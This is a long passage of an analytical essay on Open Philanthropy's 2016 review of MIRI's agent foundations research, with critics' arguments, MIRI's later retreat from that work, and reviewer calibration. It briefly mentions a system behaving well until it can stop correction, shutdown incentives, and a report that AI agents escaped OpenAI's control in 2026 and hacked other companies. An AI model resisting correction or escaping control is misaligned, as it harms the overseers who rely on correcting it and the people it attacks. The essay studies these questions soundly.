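Dewey's second doubt rested directly on expert opinion. If HRAD were very promising, he would have expected more AI researchers to speak up for it, particularly those who already cared about alignment. He thought a reasonable number of outsiders would recognise good basic science even in an unfamiliar style, so their lack of interest suggested that HRAD was not good basic science. It also suggested that HRAD did not apply to systems like the ones they were building, since they would then have found it more interesting.

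Dewey accepted that MIRI had lost some support because it worked outside academia and its researchers wrote unlike academics. But he thought the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately, which he would not expect if they were reacting mainly to style. He also pointed out that other ideas from MIRI had gained support. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on corrigibility, the problem of building a system that accepts correction, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made value alignment a central theme of his work. This second argument is stronger, because MIRI's manner was the same for all these topics and so can't fully explain why HRAD did worse. The first fits the published reviews less well, since one adviser left blank the question of how an entire paper bore on AI risk.

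Dewey also supplied the best counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI had significantly advanced philosophical decision theory, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously studied the work told him so. Yet hardly any other philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication rather than the work itself. He didn't excuse HRAD in the same way because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and been convinced. The distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the judgment of very few readers.

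The four technical advisers' assessment of HRAD was "probably the single biggest data point" behind his second doubt. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they were all likely to make the same mistake. A commenter on the essay observed that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Paul Christiano, who had begun with MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. The first commenter then listed eight other people who might have served as advisers, three of whom had since joined MIRI.

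### The alternative Dewey preferred

Dewey's third doubt was that funders might have more promising research to support than HRAD, which he tentatively considered 75% likely. He mainly had in mind an approach he called learning to reason from humans, based largely on Christiano's writing. Developers would train a system directly to reason as people do in demonstrations, or in ways people approve of. A very harmful decision could then come only from a chain of steps that humans had endorsed. The system would not need a perfect model of human values, because even with a crude one it could tell that people don't want to be killed and that it is wise to ask before doing something drastic.

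The approach suited existing research, so Dewey would have been very surprised if it had not applied to early advanced AI. He also expected that if ignorance of the foundations was dangerous, some of the resulting failures would show up in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them. He conceded that others would not, because a system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it.

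Commenters questioned the comparison. One suspected that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because fewer people had tried to find fault with it, and asked how a system restricted to reasoning that people approve of could keep up with a rival whose developers accepted any method that worked. Christiano agreed that his ideas had received less discussion, but said they were also more concrete and so easier to criticise. He added that many of their problems would also turn up in MIRI's approach. For example, an ideal reasoner that learns by weighing hypotheses can generalise badly for much the same reasons as a neural network.

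Given the first two doubts, Dewey put the chance that mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI at about 20% if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research, and considered that the right figure for a funding decision. He did not show how he got from one number to the other, and both are best read as his impressions.

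He would not go much lower, because he also trusted the expertise of MIRI's researchers. They had thought carefully about the problem for years and were far more optimistic than he was, and he thought it would be wrong to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth. Someone who trusts experts consistently has to include the experts who do the work, even though they have a stake in it.

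A 10% chance was enough to make Dewey "excited to support at least some HRAD work", especially because few other funders would. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep gathering evidence and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

Dewey would most likely have changed his mind if someone had shown that HRAD, or any similar theory, could predict or repair a fault in a real AI system. One participant in the discussion suggested looking at AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it has to estimate the result of a calculation too large to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. More advocates among AI researchers would also have helped persuade him, though he could not say how many he would need. Serious problems with learning from humans would have made him more hopeful about HRAD but more pessimistic about alignment research in general.

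### Lewis on the choice of papers

Gregory Lewis had argued more bluntly in 2016, in an Effective Altruism Forum exchange with Soares and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI. Bensinger had described the review as mainly about whether agent foundations was useful for alignment and whether MIRI had made good technical progress on it. Lewis thought this understated how bad the verdict was for MIRI, because the review was negative on both questions.

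The poor verdict on progress worried him more. Because AI risk is so obscure, he wanted people to try many approaches, including ones most experts would reject, but that is no reason to fund one that is carried out badly. He considered the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student harsh. He also noticed that many of the funder's reasons for giving any money had nothing to do with the research, and that there was little of the other evidence he would look for, such as academic endorsements and collaborations.

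Soares agreed that two of the papers were technically easy, but said their value lay in the insight that had led to them. Lewis thought this made matters worse. Outsiders already doubted MIRI's technical quality, so MIRI should have used the chance to dispel that doubt by sending whatever would look best to an academic. He thought its failure to do so was "a pretty surprising error".

Lewis also found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI. If such people still could not see the point of the research, he thought it was more likely to be misguided or weak than too subtle to explain. Blaming their lack of understanding, he wrote, made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

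Lewis's complaint about the papers is only partly fair, since Open Philanthropy's own criteria had shaped the selection. Soares attributed the rest to a misunderstanding about the purpose of the external reviews. MIRI had also published only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so there was little to choose from. That small number excuses the selection, but it also lends some support to Lewis's wider complaint about MIRI's output.

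Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost and, at Shulman's request, paid the money to MIRI. He took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. But the bet was on Open Philanthropy's opinion, which could change without any improvement in MIRI's research.

### Cotton-Barratt's middle position

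Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, read the same review and donated to MIRI for the first time. He wrote in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016) that he sided with the advisers who thought solving the problems MIRI works on could help. He was not convinced that MIRI's agenda was the one AI safety needed, but no other agenda had convinced him either.

He called the verdict on MIRI's progress "quite unfair". He could believe that the most talented of the Oxford mathematics graduate students he knew might have produced the reviewed work, but he thought Open Philanthropy's wording implied a much lower standard. He suspected that the reviewers had looked for difficult solutions when the achievement was to state the problem precisely, since a theorem may be easy to prove once someone has found the right definition.

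Jacob Steinhardt, one of the four advisers, disputed this in the comments. He said that he and other reviewers cared a lot about building theory, and he quoted one who had asked about the definition rather than the difficulty of the proof: why were the conditions in the inductive coherence paper the right ones? Steinhardt thought nobody could judge a definition without seeing what others could build on it. Cotton-Barratt admitted that he had not "quite done my homework", and restated the disagreement as whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly, or not building anything useful. He leaned towards giving MIRI the benefit of the doubt. He thought Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI could not clearly express the value of the work, there might not be much value in it.

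Each failed attempt to explain the ideas lowered his confidence in them, because natural and correct ideas tend to have good explanations. But he had once thought decision theory was largely irrelevant to AI safety. MIRI staff tried repeatedly to explain how it could matter, and he came to see it only over a year later.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an experience like that can change the inference. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 20% chance of being valuable, and expects researchers with a worthless agenda to fail to convince a good reviewer 90% of the time. If researchers with a valuable agenda would fail only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that this one is valuable from 20% to about 8%. If they would fail 70% of the time, because the subject is young and they explain it poorly, the chance falls only to about 16%. Lewis in effect assumed something like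 the lower failure rate, and Cotton-Barratt had a reason to assume a higher one. But a single success after a year of trying is weak evidence about the rate, and it comes from someone who was willing to keep listening.

Cotton-Barratt still thought MIRI's researchers probably put too little effort into explaining their foundations, and that they sometimes tried to persuade readers their approach was right when they should have shown where it might not apply. If the real reason for an assumption was a "slightly incoherent intuition", he wanted them to say so, because others could then work out which parts to examine.

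### The advisers' forecast ten years on

The review made one forecast that can be partly checked against events. It predicted that HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast would fail if such AI arrived by about 2036 and HRAD proved important in making it safe.

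Halfway through the period, the condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2016. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) described AI as regularly making impressive breakthroughs in mathematics and as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. By November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not (*AI #195*). The systems behind these claims are large neural networks.

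Not everyone expects current AI methods to lead to AGI. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, expects the main danger to come from a learning algorithm like the human brain's, which he considers different from language models and more powerful. If he is right, current progress is weaker evidence about the forecast than it seems.

MIRI's own judgment of its work has moved much closer to the advisers'. In 2017 it made a new, engineering-heavy research programme its main focus, and in 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in January 2024 that MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and now thought it more likely that people could build a catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no new algorithms. In a poll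 of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote, where she said she thought research was still what MIRI did best over the longer run. She wanted to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had lost confidence that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. More than a month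 later, he had still not found funding.

That December, MIRI said it still supported some alignment research, but that the field had moved "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, MIRI (2025) listed a communications team and a governance team, both working to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI's updates from 2026 include a new channel for AI news and a memo on China's willingness to cooperate over AI.

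### Why the forecast is only partly confirmed

MIRI lost hope in agent foundations for much the same reason the advisers doubted it. If powerful AI arrives soon, the theory will not be ready. The advisers deserve credit for seeing this in 2016, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for listening to them.

The team's departure also makes the forecast harder to test. Dewey gave a 10% chance that HRAD would help if it reached a high level of maturity, which it never did. MIRI made no effort to enlarge the team in 2021 and 2022, and then let its members go. Because the work stopped early, it would have failed to help whether or not the idea behind it was sound.

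The larger gap is that research can be finished in time and still not solve the problem. Suppose one agenda would solve the problem but needs 40 years, while another will be ready in five and doesn't work. Someone who predicts powerful AI in 15 years can correctly dismiss the first agenda without learning anything about the second. The advisers' forecast concerned only the risk of finishing too late. Open Philanthropy's broader conclusion, that other research had more potential to reduce the risk from AI, also needs evidence that the other research works.

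MIRI denies that its change of direction supports the agenda Dewey preferred. In its 2024 strategy update, it said that the rest of the field was mostly working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. Although MIRI is not a neutral judge of its rivals, its change of direction can't count as evidence for their work.

Christiano later co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it, and AI companies have used the method widely. Dewey was right that something like this would apply to real systems, but the method is looser than the one he described, because people usually rate what a system produces rather than approve each step of its reasoning.

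The approach has not made those systems reliably safe either. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents escaped OpenAI's control in 2026 and hacked other companies. These may be the early, informative failures that Dewey hoped for, but it is unknown whether better foundations would have prevented them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Christiano, the approach's main architect, has "finally" sounded the alarm. His warning does not prove that the approach has failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem is nearly solved.

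Interest in formal foundations has meanwhile appeared elsewhere. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. The founders want precise definitions of safety and systems with guarantees that people can analyse before deployment, since testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. They share MIRI's preference for getting the definitions right first, but they are not reviving its agenda, so they are not quite the advocates Dewey was waiting for.

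The forecast also depends on how fast AI develops, and MIRI is now trying to halt that development. When the agent foundations team left MIRI, a reader of its June 2024 newsletter asked why it would stop sponsoring research that a halt was supposed to allow time for. A long enough halt would remove the advisers' main reason for thinking the work would come too late. Their doubts about whether real systems would ever resemble the theory would remain.

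## The case that outside reviewers apply the wrong standard

The argument for trusting outside experts assumes that they are looking for the right thing. MIRI replied to the 2016 review that often they were not. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered 24 extracts from the nine published reviews. He accepted much of the criticism and said he agreed with "pretty much all" of the harshest review. But he complained that some reviewers had judged MIRI's papers by the habits of established subfields, which MIRI had deliberately left behind.

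He thought a small nonprofit would contribute most by working on questions that fit no existing field, since some deep problems might be fairly easy but poorly suited to the usual tools. An organisation that chooses its questions this way will repeatedly face reviewers who would have chosen different ones. The complaint is therefore plausible in general, but one still has to check it against what the reviewers wrote.

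### Exponential running time

Both external reviewers of the inductive coherence paper objected to the running time of its algorithm. One of them put it at doubly exponential in the stage number *n*, which means roughly 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. That is about 4 billion steps at stage 5, and a number with more than 300 digits at stage 10.

Soares answered that MIRI wanted to extend the theory of ideal reasoning to questions about what programs will do, not to find a practical algorithm. The usual starting point is Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced it. No computer can do this exactly, however long it runs, and it doesn't explain how to reason about a mathematical conjecture. Soares wrote that in this context "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress.

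He was right that the reviewers applied the wrong standard, but he claimed slightly too much, since Abram Demski's earlier scheme was already computable.

Judging the algorithm by MIRI's standard would probably not have changed either verdict, because both reviewers had other objections. Soares conceded one of these, the lack of natural examples, and answered it after the review with an example from arithmetic. The standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic include infinitely many that allow proofs by induction, and the older methods treat these as independent of one another. If each axiom had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that the first 100 all held would be about 1 in 38,000, and for the whole infinite list it would be zero. A reasoner can't assume something with zero probability and reason from there, so it could never take arithmetic as given.

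So the objection about speed was mismatched, while the verdicts in which it appeared probably were not.

### Standard methods for online learning

The reviewer who checked the proofs of the delayed-feedback paper thought its authors had overlooked the obvious method, the exponentially weighted average forecaster, which the reviewer called the simplest algorithm of all. It predicts a weighted average of the experts' predictions, and each expert's weight shrinks exponentially as that expert's losses add up. The reviewer expected it to handle delays as well as any other algorithm.

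Soares replied that the authors had designed their coin game to defeat this kind of method, and the arithmetic supports him. If the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler who always bets on heads is at least 166 points ahead of the cautious forecaster who always says 50%. At a typical learning rate of 0.1, the standard algorithm then gives the gambler about 17 million times as much weight. It therefore predicts heads with near certainty for all 10,000 rounds of the fifth coin. It loses almost nothing if that coin lands heads but about 10,000 points if it lands tails, while the cautious forecaster loses 2,500 either way.

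A natural repair is to make later rounds count for less. Garrabrant and colleagues considered weighting round *n* in proportion to 1/*n*, which gives every coin in the original game about the same influence. They then changed the game so that the *k*th coin lasts for 10 to the power 10ᵏ rounds. Under the 1/*n* weights, a coin's influence depends on how much the logarithm of the round number grows while that coin is in use, and in the new game this growth is ten times larger for each coin than for the one before. The latest coin again accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, and the gamblers regain their advantage. One could choose new weights for each new game, but they thought this would amount to telling the learner in advance which forecaster to trust.

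The reviewer was mistaken about the algorithm. The paper already explained why, though it described the method without naming it. The reviewer probably read the paper as an ordinary contribution to online learning. The adviser who reviewed it also wondered why the authors had avoided standard techniques. Before the reviews came in, Soares had predicted complaints that the paper ignored obvious simplifications, most of which would have removed the paper's connection to the problem MIRI cared about.

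The reviewer asked whether the learner was predicting one type of computation or several, and thought the setting made little sense in either case. Soares acknowledged that it was a "weird setup" and explained that MIRI wanted a system to face all computations at once. Every possible program runs side by side, and each result is announced as it arrives (for example, machine 37 has halted with output 1). The learner has to predict the results of the programs that have not finished.

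The reviewer's advice to use a standard method did not fit the paper, because it addressed a more familiar question. The authors were partly to blame, since Soares admitted that their notation was more unusual than necessary. A better explanation might have softened the reviewer's overall verdict a little, but the verdict also depended on the paper's strong assumptions and on a more serious problem.

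### The gaps in the proof

The more serious problem was the proof of the main theorem. In one step, the authors applied a bound that is valid for a number fixed in advance to one that depends on chance. The reviewer used an extreme case to show why this fails. The probability that a random quantity is at least as large as itself is 1, but the bound would give a smaller figure. The authors had also asserted without proof that a series of random quantities formed a Markov chain, meaning that each one depends on the past only through the one before it, and had defined some quantities in a way that seemed to use information from the future.

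Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, wrote the clarifications MIRI added to it. Soares says they confirm that the definitions use only past observations and that the series is a Markov chain. He doesn't mention the misapplied bound.

The gap in the proof was a valid criticism by any standard, and especially by MIRI's. Sound theorems are one of the main forms of progress in agent foundations, so a gap in a proof matters more there than a slow algorithm. The reviewer didn't need an opinion about the future of AI to find the gap. It also surprised Soares, who had told Open Philanthropy that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

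### Double Q-learning as a model of safety research

The inductive coherence adviser held up a correction to Q-learning, called double Q-learning, as good research. Ordinary Q-learning overestimates the value of a situation because it uses the highest estimate among the available actions, which is often too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. In this example, that lowers the average to the correct value of 0.

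Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort, but he expected machine-learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help, so MIRI would add less there. He thought the real disagreement was about whether AI research needed a change as large as the shift from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning, and whether a dedicated group could bring it about. He was much more pessimistic than the advisers about making powerful systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason.

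Both sides understood what double Q-learning and inductive coherence do, but they disagreed about relevance because they expected different futures. Events so far support the advisers' view on whether research could redirect the field, since deep learning has become more dominant. It is still unknown whether deep learning systems can be made safe without better theory.

The adviser also suggested studying how well AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning from different board positions fit together, which Soares did not discuss in his reply. If AlphaGo can win from one position, it can also win from any position where one of its moves leads there, so its estimates should fit together much as inductive coherence requires of logical statements. The adviser expected that studying how this fit changes as the program searches further and trains longer would easily give stronger results than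 the paper's. This suggestion is harder to dismiss than the comparison with double Q-learning, because the adviser addressed something close to MIRI's own question and proposed a better way to answer it.

### Which standard MIRI wanted

Calling a judgment mismatched requires knowing what question the researchers were trying to answer. In his reply, Soares said that MIRI's researchers imagine designing an aligned AI with an absurdly powerful computer, perhaps one the size of Jupiter, and look for obstacles that would remain even then. They don't usually start from an imagined disaster and work backwards. He compared the method to tugging on loose threads, and said that choosing a thread was a matter of mathematical intuition, which he had found very hard to pass on to others.

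A reviewer can use this description to judge whether a paper removes an obstacle, but not whether the obstacle was worth removing. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, tried to fill the gap by collecting the arguments people had made for this research. They read the published and informal literature, consulted people who had taken positions in the debate, and found four arguments that partly conflict:

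- **Incidental utility:** the research sheds light on some safety questions, whether or not it is the best use of anyone's time.
- **Deconfusion:** people who are less confused about what agents are will be better at finding and fixing safety problems, and have no hope of aligning advanced AI otherwise.
- **Precise specification:** the research will lead to a theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up.
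- **Prediction:** the research will lead to a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however its developers made it.

A paper that clears up a confusion but gives engineers nothing to build with counts as progress by the standard of deconfusion, but not necessarily by that of precise specification. Rice and Manheim read Daniel Dewey as attacking the hope for an exact theory, since he doubted that such a theory would apply to real systems. They list Soares among the defenders of deconfusion, and they found nobody at MIRI who had argued for prediction. So Dewey may have been arguing in part against a claim that MIRI was not making.

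That supports Soares up to a point. But six years after the review, Rice and Manheim also called the agenda's account of how it would help with alignment "vague", and said that its defenders sometimes used more than one argument or didn't make clear which one they meant. Reviewers in 2016 can hardly be blamed for missing a standard that the agenda's own supporters had not agreed on.

### Good ideas that look obvious

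Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that reviewers would especially undervalue the most useful ideas. In an email written before the reviews and reprinted by Soares, he predicted that the techniques that finally make AI safe would have "very simple cores", perhaps three paragraphs long, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would assume they could have thought of the idea themselves. His example was Judea Pearl's causal models, whose central concept is simple even though many of the proofs about them are hard.

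Yudkowsky saw progress mainly as getting problems stated clearly. At first people only joked that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI's off switch. Then Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, a way of setting an AI's goals so that it has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. The proposal didn't work, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a large step because anyone who had seen it fail would know there was a problem to solve.

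One reviewer thought a graduate student could derive the delayed-feedback paper's results in a day or two, but this does little harm to the paper if Soares was right about what it achieved. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he told Gregory Lewis that the proof had taken less than a week. He said the achievement was noticing that existing theories of ideal reasoning lacked two separate abilities, which were respecting the logical relations between statements and learning from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. Scott Garrabrant then noticed that the obvious way of getting either ability rules out the other, and he was the main author of the two papers that illustrate this clash. MIRI had originally presented the clash itself as the result, but the reviewers judged the papers one at a time.

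One adviser found little of use in the inductive coherence paper, but wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting and might lead to something more exciting. The adviser remained "not super optimistic" and still gave the paper a low rating. The published reviews contain nothing closer to a separate rating on the authors' own question. The adviser's remark suggests that a submission focused on this difficulty would have attracted more interest, but perhaps not much more.

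Worthless ideas also look obvious, so reviewers can't use obviousness to tell them from the important ideas Yudkowsky describes. He also wrote that wherever MIRI's solution to a problem looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around". By that reasoning, reviewers should have been least impressed by the theorem-proving paper, which was the one they rated most impressive. A funder who accepts this reasoning has to stop treating difficulty as a sign of quality, even when it counts in MIRI's favour.

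### What an unimpressed reviewer proves

The invented example about Cotton-Barratt's experience showed that a failure to convince reviewers means less if good work often fails too. A likelihood ratio puts this into one number:

L = P(unimpressed, if the work is good) ÷ P(unimpressed, if the work is bad)

If reviewers are as likely to be unimpressed by good work as by bad work, an unimpressed review gives the funder no reason to change how likely they think the work is to be good, and neither do ten more reviews like it.

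Soares's forecasts to Open Philanthropy supply one of the two probabilities in this ratio. He gave inductive coherence a 20% chance of a good verdict from each external reviewer. Since he believed in the research, this can be read as an 80% chance that a reviewer would be unimpressed by good work. Nobody wrote down the other probability, which is how often the same reviewers would be unimpressed by worthless work. If that figure were 95%, L would be about 0.84, and a funder who began with a 50% chance that the work was good should drop to about 46% after an unfavorable verdict. A good verdict should move the same funder much further, from 50% to 80%, because good work would receive one 20% of the time and worthless work 5%.

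If reviewers can't tell good work from bad, their praise is no more reliable than their criticism, so anyone who uses this argument to dismiss negative reviews should also dismiss positive ones.

The case is also weaker for the technical advisers than for the outside academics, because Soares expected the advisers to be kinder. Asked how they would rate the progress in inductive coherence on MIRI's own terms, he gave 45% to "good" and 15% to "bad". Suppose an adviser would be unimpressed by good work 55% of the time and by bad work 95% of the time. A funder who is 50% confident that the work is good should then drop to about 37% if an adviser is unimpressed. The one adviser whose review of the inductive coherence paper is public thought it did little about the problem, even if the problem was real. But Soares had also warned that most advisers would feel unsure why MIRI cared about logical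 uncertainty, and this adviser admitted to possibly misjudging the result. That pushes L back towards 1, though it's hard to say how far.

L also differs between criticisms. Reviewers would call almost any first algorithm in this area slow, so that complaint has an L close to 1. They find holes in careless proofs much more often than in careful ones, so the gaps in the delayed-feedback paper should count for more. A funder can learn a lot by asking of each complaint whether an excellent paper would also have attracted it.

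### How Soares's predictions turned out

Soares sent his forecasts to Nick Beckstead before seeing any reviews, and warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers. The forecasts allow a rough test of how well he understood the external reviewers. A common measure is the Brier score, which adds up, for each review, the squared differences between the probability he gave each of the three outcomes and the result, counted as 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

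| Paper | Forecast (bad / meh / good) | External reviews as coded | Score per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | meh, meh | 0.24 |
| Unbounded delays | 35% / 57% / 8% | bad, bad | 0.75 |
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 25% / 65% / 10% | good | 1.30 |

The mean score over the five reviews is about 0.66. Giving each outcome the same chance would have scored 0.67, so on this coding Soares did no better than someone with no information.

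The score can't show whether Soares had any skill at predicting reviewers. Five reviews are a tiny sample, and this author chose the labels because the reviewers did not use Soares's scale. Coding both reviews of the delayed-feedback paper as "meh", because each found something sound in it, improves the mean to 0.48. Instead coding the less friendly review of inductive coherence as "bad" worsens it to 0.82.

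His written comments are more informative. He expected reviewers to find the inductive coherence paper well written and mathematically correct but to wonder what it was for, and one reviewer wrote almost exactly that. He also correctly predicted that people would ask why the delayed-feedback paper avoided standard methods, but he was wrong about its proof.

Soares's predictions were most clearly wrong for the theorem-proving paper, which accounts for about two-fifths of their total error. He expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had shown to be impossible. The actual reviewer, who knew the subfield well, explained how the paper gets around Gödel's limit and called it "exceptionally well-written". So at least some of MIRI's work could impress outsiders. This paper fitted an existing field and could earn credit by that field's usual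 standards. The delayed-feedback paper also went to people who knew its nominal field, but Soares had warned that its problem didn't really belong there.

### Soares on what went wrong

In the exchange with Lewis a few months after the grant, Soares blamed himself for much of the trouble. He thought three of the results MIRI had submitted were poorly suited to outside review. If he had been choosing papers to impress a stranger, he might have replaced the two on logical uncertainty with one by Andrew Critch on when programs can safely cooperate and the one on agents that learn to predict each other, which Open Philanthropy had turned down.

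He had tried to say something like this beforehand. When he gave the delayed-feedback paper only an 8% chance of a good verdict from external reviewers, he meant that the paper was weak evidence of what MIRI could do, and that even the advisers would need to talk to MIRI about the details. By his later account, Open Philanthropy thought he meant that the external reviews would reveal little but the internal ones would still be informative. MIRI was therefore surprised when Open Philanthropy gave the internal reviews significant weight, and Open Philanthropy had not expected that reaction.

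Conversations with Dewey had gone wrong in a different way. Dewey began by asking which specific failure an advanced AI would show only if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly, but later thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research to prevent particular failures, and that he considered preventing them a poor test of whether research would matter. Partway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, which revealed many misunderstandings, including ideas that Soares believed he had explained but that Dewey had taken to mean something very different. Soares concluded that he should have had Dewey explain MIRI's views back to him much earlier.

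This is good evidence that a sympathetic, well-prepared reader can spend weeks on an agenda and still misunderstand it. It is weaker evidence that misunderstandings decided the outcome. The misunderstandings had surfaced before Dewey wrote his 2017 essay, and Soares broadly accepted its summary of the case for MIRI's work, but Dewey was still doubtful. By then, their differences were probably mostly real disagreement rather than misunderstanding.

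### Funders who cannot recognise expertise

Alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader argument about what funders can know. In *What Money Cannot Buy*, a February 2020 essay listed on the discussion site LessWrong, he argues that money buys expertise only for people who can already recognise it. One of his examples is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. Some country people already believed, correctly, that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a much milder disease, were safe from smallpox. The king could have paid any price for a cure or protection, but he had no way to tell people who knew something from people who merely sounded confident.

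Wentworth's follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, updates the example with Jeff Bezos. Spending a billion dollars in the right way would probably cure cancer within five years, and someone may even know what that way is. But Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands of others who claim to know, some of whom sincerely believe they do.

Hiring advisers doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to choose them. Four logicians might well have given Open Philanthropy a different report than its four advisers did. To decide which group to believe, Open Philanthropy would have needed some of the expertise it was trying to hire.

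Readers of Wentworth's essay suggested two ways for outsiders to judge research. A funder can look at results, since a well-run trial shows whether a treatment works without anyone having to judge the doctor. A reviewer can also check an answer, which is often easier than finding it. The reviewer who found the gaps in MIRI's proof did this without having to share MIRI's views. Neither approach helps much in judging whether research is relevant. Nobody can run a trial of an alignment agenda on AI systems that don't exist yet, and one reader objected that the hard part is working out which questions to ask.

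Wentworth's argument can protect any work from criticism. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can also say that physicists lack the background to appreciate it, and that their scorn is what one would expect if the machine worked. One reader pointed out that a post warning about snake oil might itself be snake oil. A funder who always accepts this defence will have no grounds for rejecting anyone who offers it.

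The argument also gives funders no reason to choose MIRI. If funders can't tell real experts from mistaken ones, neither a poor review of MIRI's research nor MIRI's confidence in it is a good basis for deciding whether to fund it.

Soares did accept MIRI's track record as a test. He wrote in his reply that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge objectively as it solved, or failed to solve, its chosen problems. By 2024 that record had not persuaded Soares himself that the work would produce significant results in time.

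## The case for funding research without agreeing on its value

A funder can choose which research to support even when evaluators can't agree on which framework is right. It can give one well-informed person the final say, let several people each direct part of the budget, or choose at random among proposals that pass a basic check. With any of these methods, the funder knowingly pays for some research that most evaluators would have turned down.

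### Hits-based giving

Four months before Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, Holden Karnofsky set out the reasoning in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally promising. A funder who thinks this way can accept many failures if the successes are large enough, and Open Philanthropy was willing to consider projects that were more than 90% likely to fail.

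Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. These cases show that such successes happen, but he chose them because they had worked, so we can't infer from them how many similar gambles failed.

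A funder looking for neglected ideas can't simply follow expert consensus, because ideas that experts already like tend to be funded already. Karnofsky wanted to know what experts thought, and would have seen it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with him. Where experts disagreed, he was willing to side with a few of them.

He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. He argued that a compromise among many people is usually easy to defend but unlikely to be exceptional. His ideal grant began with a trusted staff member who knew a field deeply and was very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciated. The idea might sound strange at first, but the staff member would already have thought about the obvious objections.

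In 2016, MIRI fitted only half of this description. Its approach was unusual and few people appreciated it, but most of those who had studied it for Open Philanthropy had serious doubts. A hits-based funder would not be put off just by the 10% chance of success that Daniel Dewey later gave MIRI's research, but would still need to know roughly what the chance is. If it is 0.1%, the same research is worth a hundredth as much, and the disagreement about MIRI was largely over this number. Karnofsky's argument explains why a funder should back some research that will probably fail, but it does not help the funder choose which research to back.

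### The later MIRI grants

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence concerned logical induction, the one result MIRI had not written up by the 2016 review.

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. Every mathematical statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner thinks a statement is 30% likely to be true, it will buy or sell the contract for 30 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited sum.

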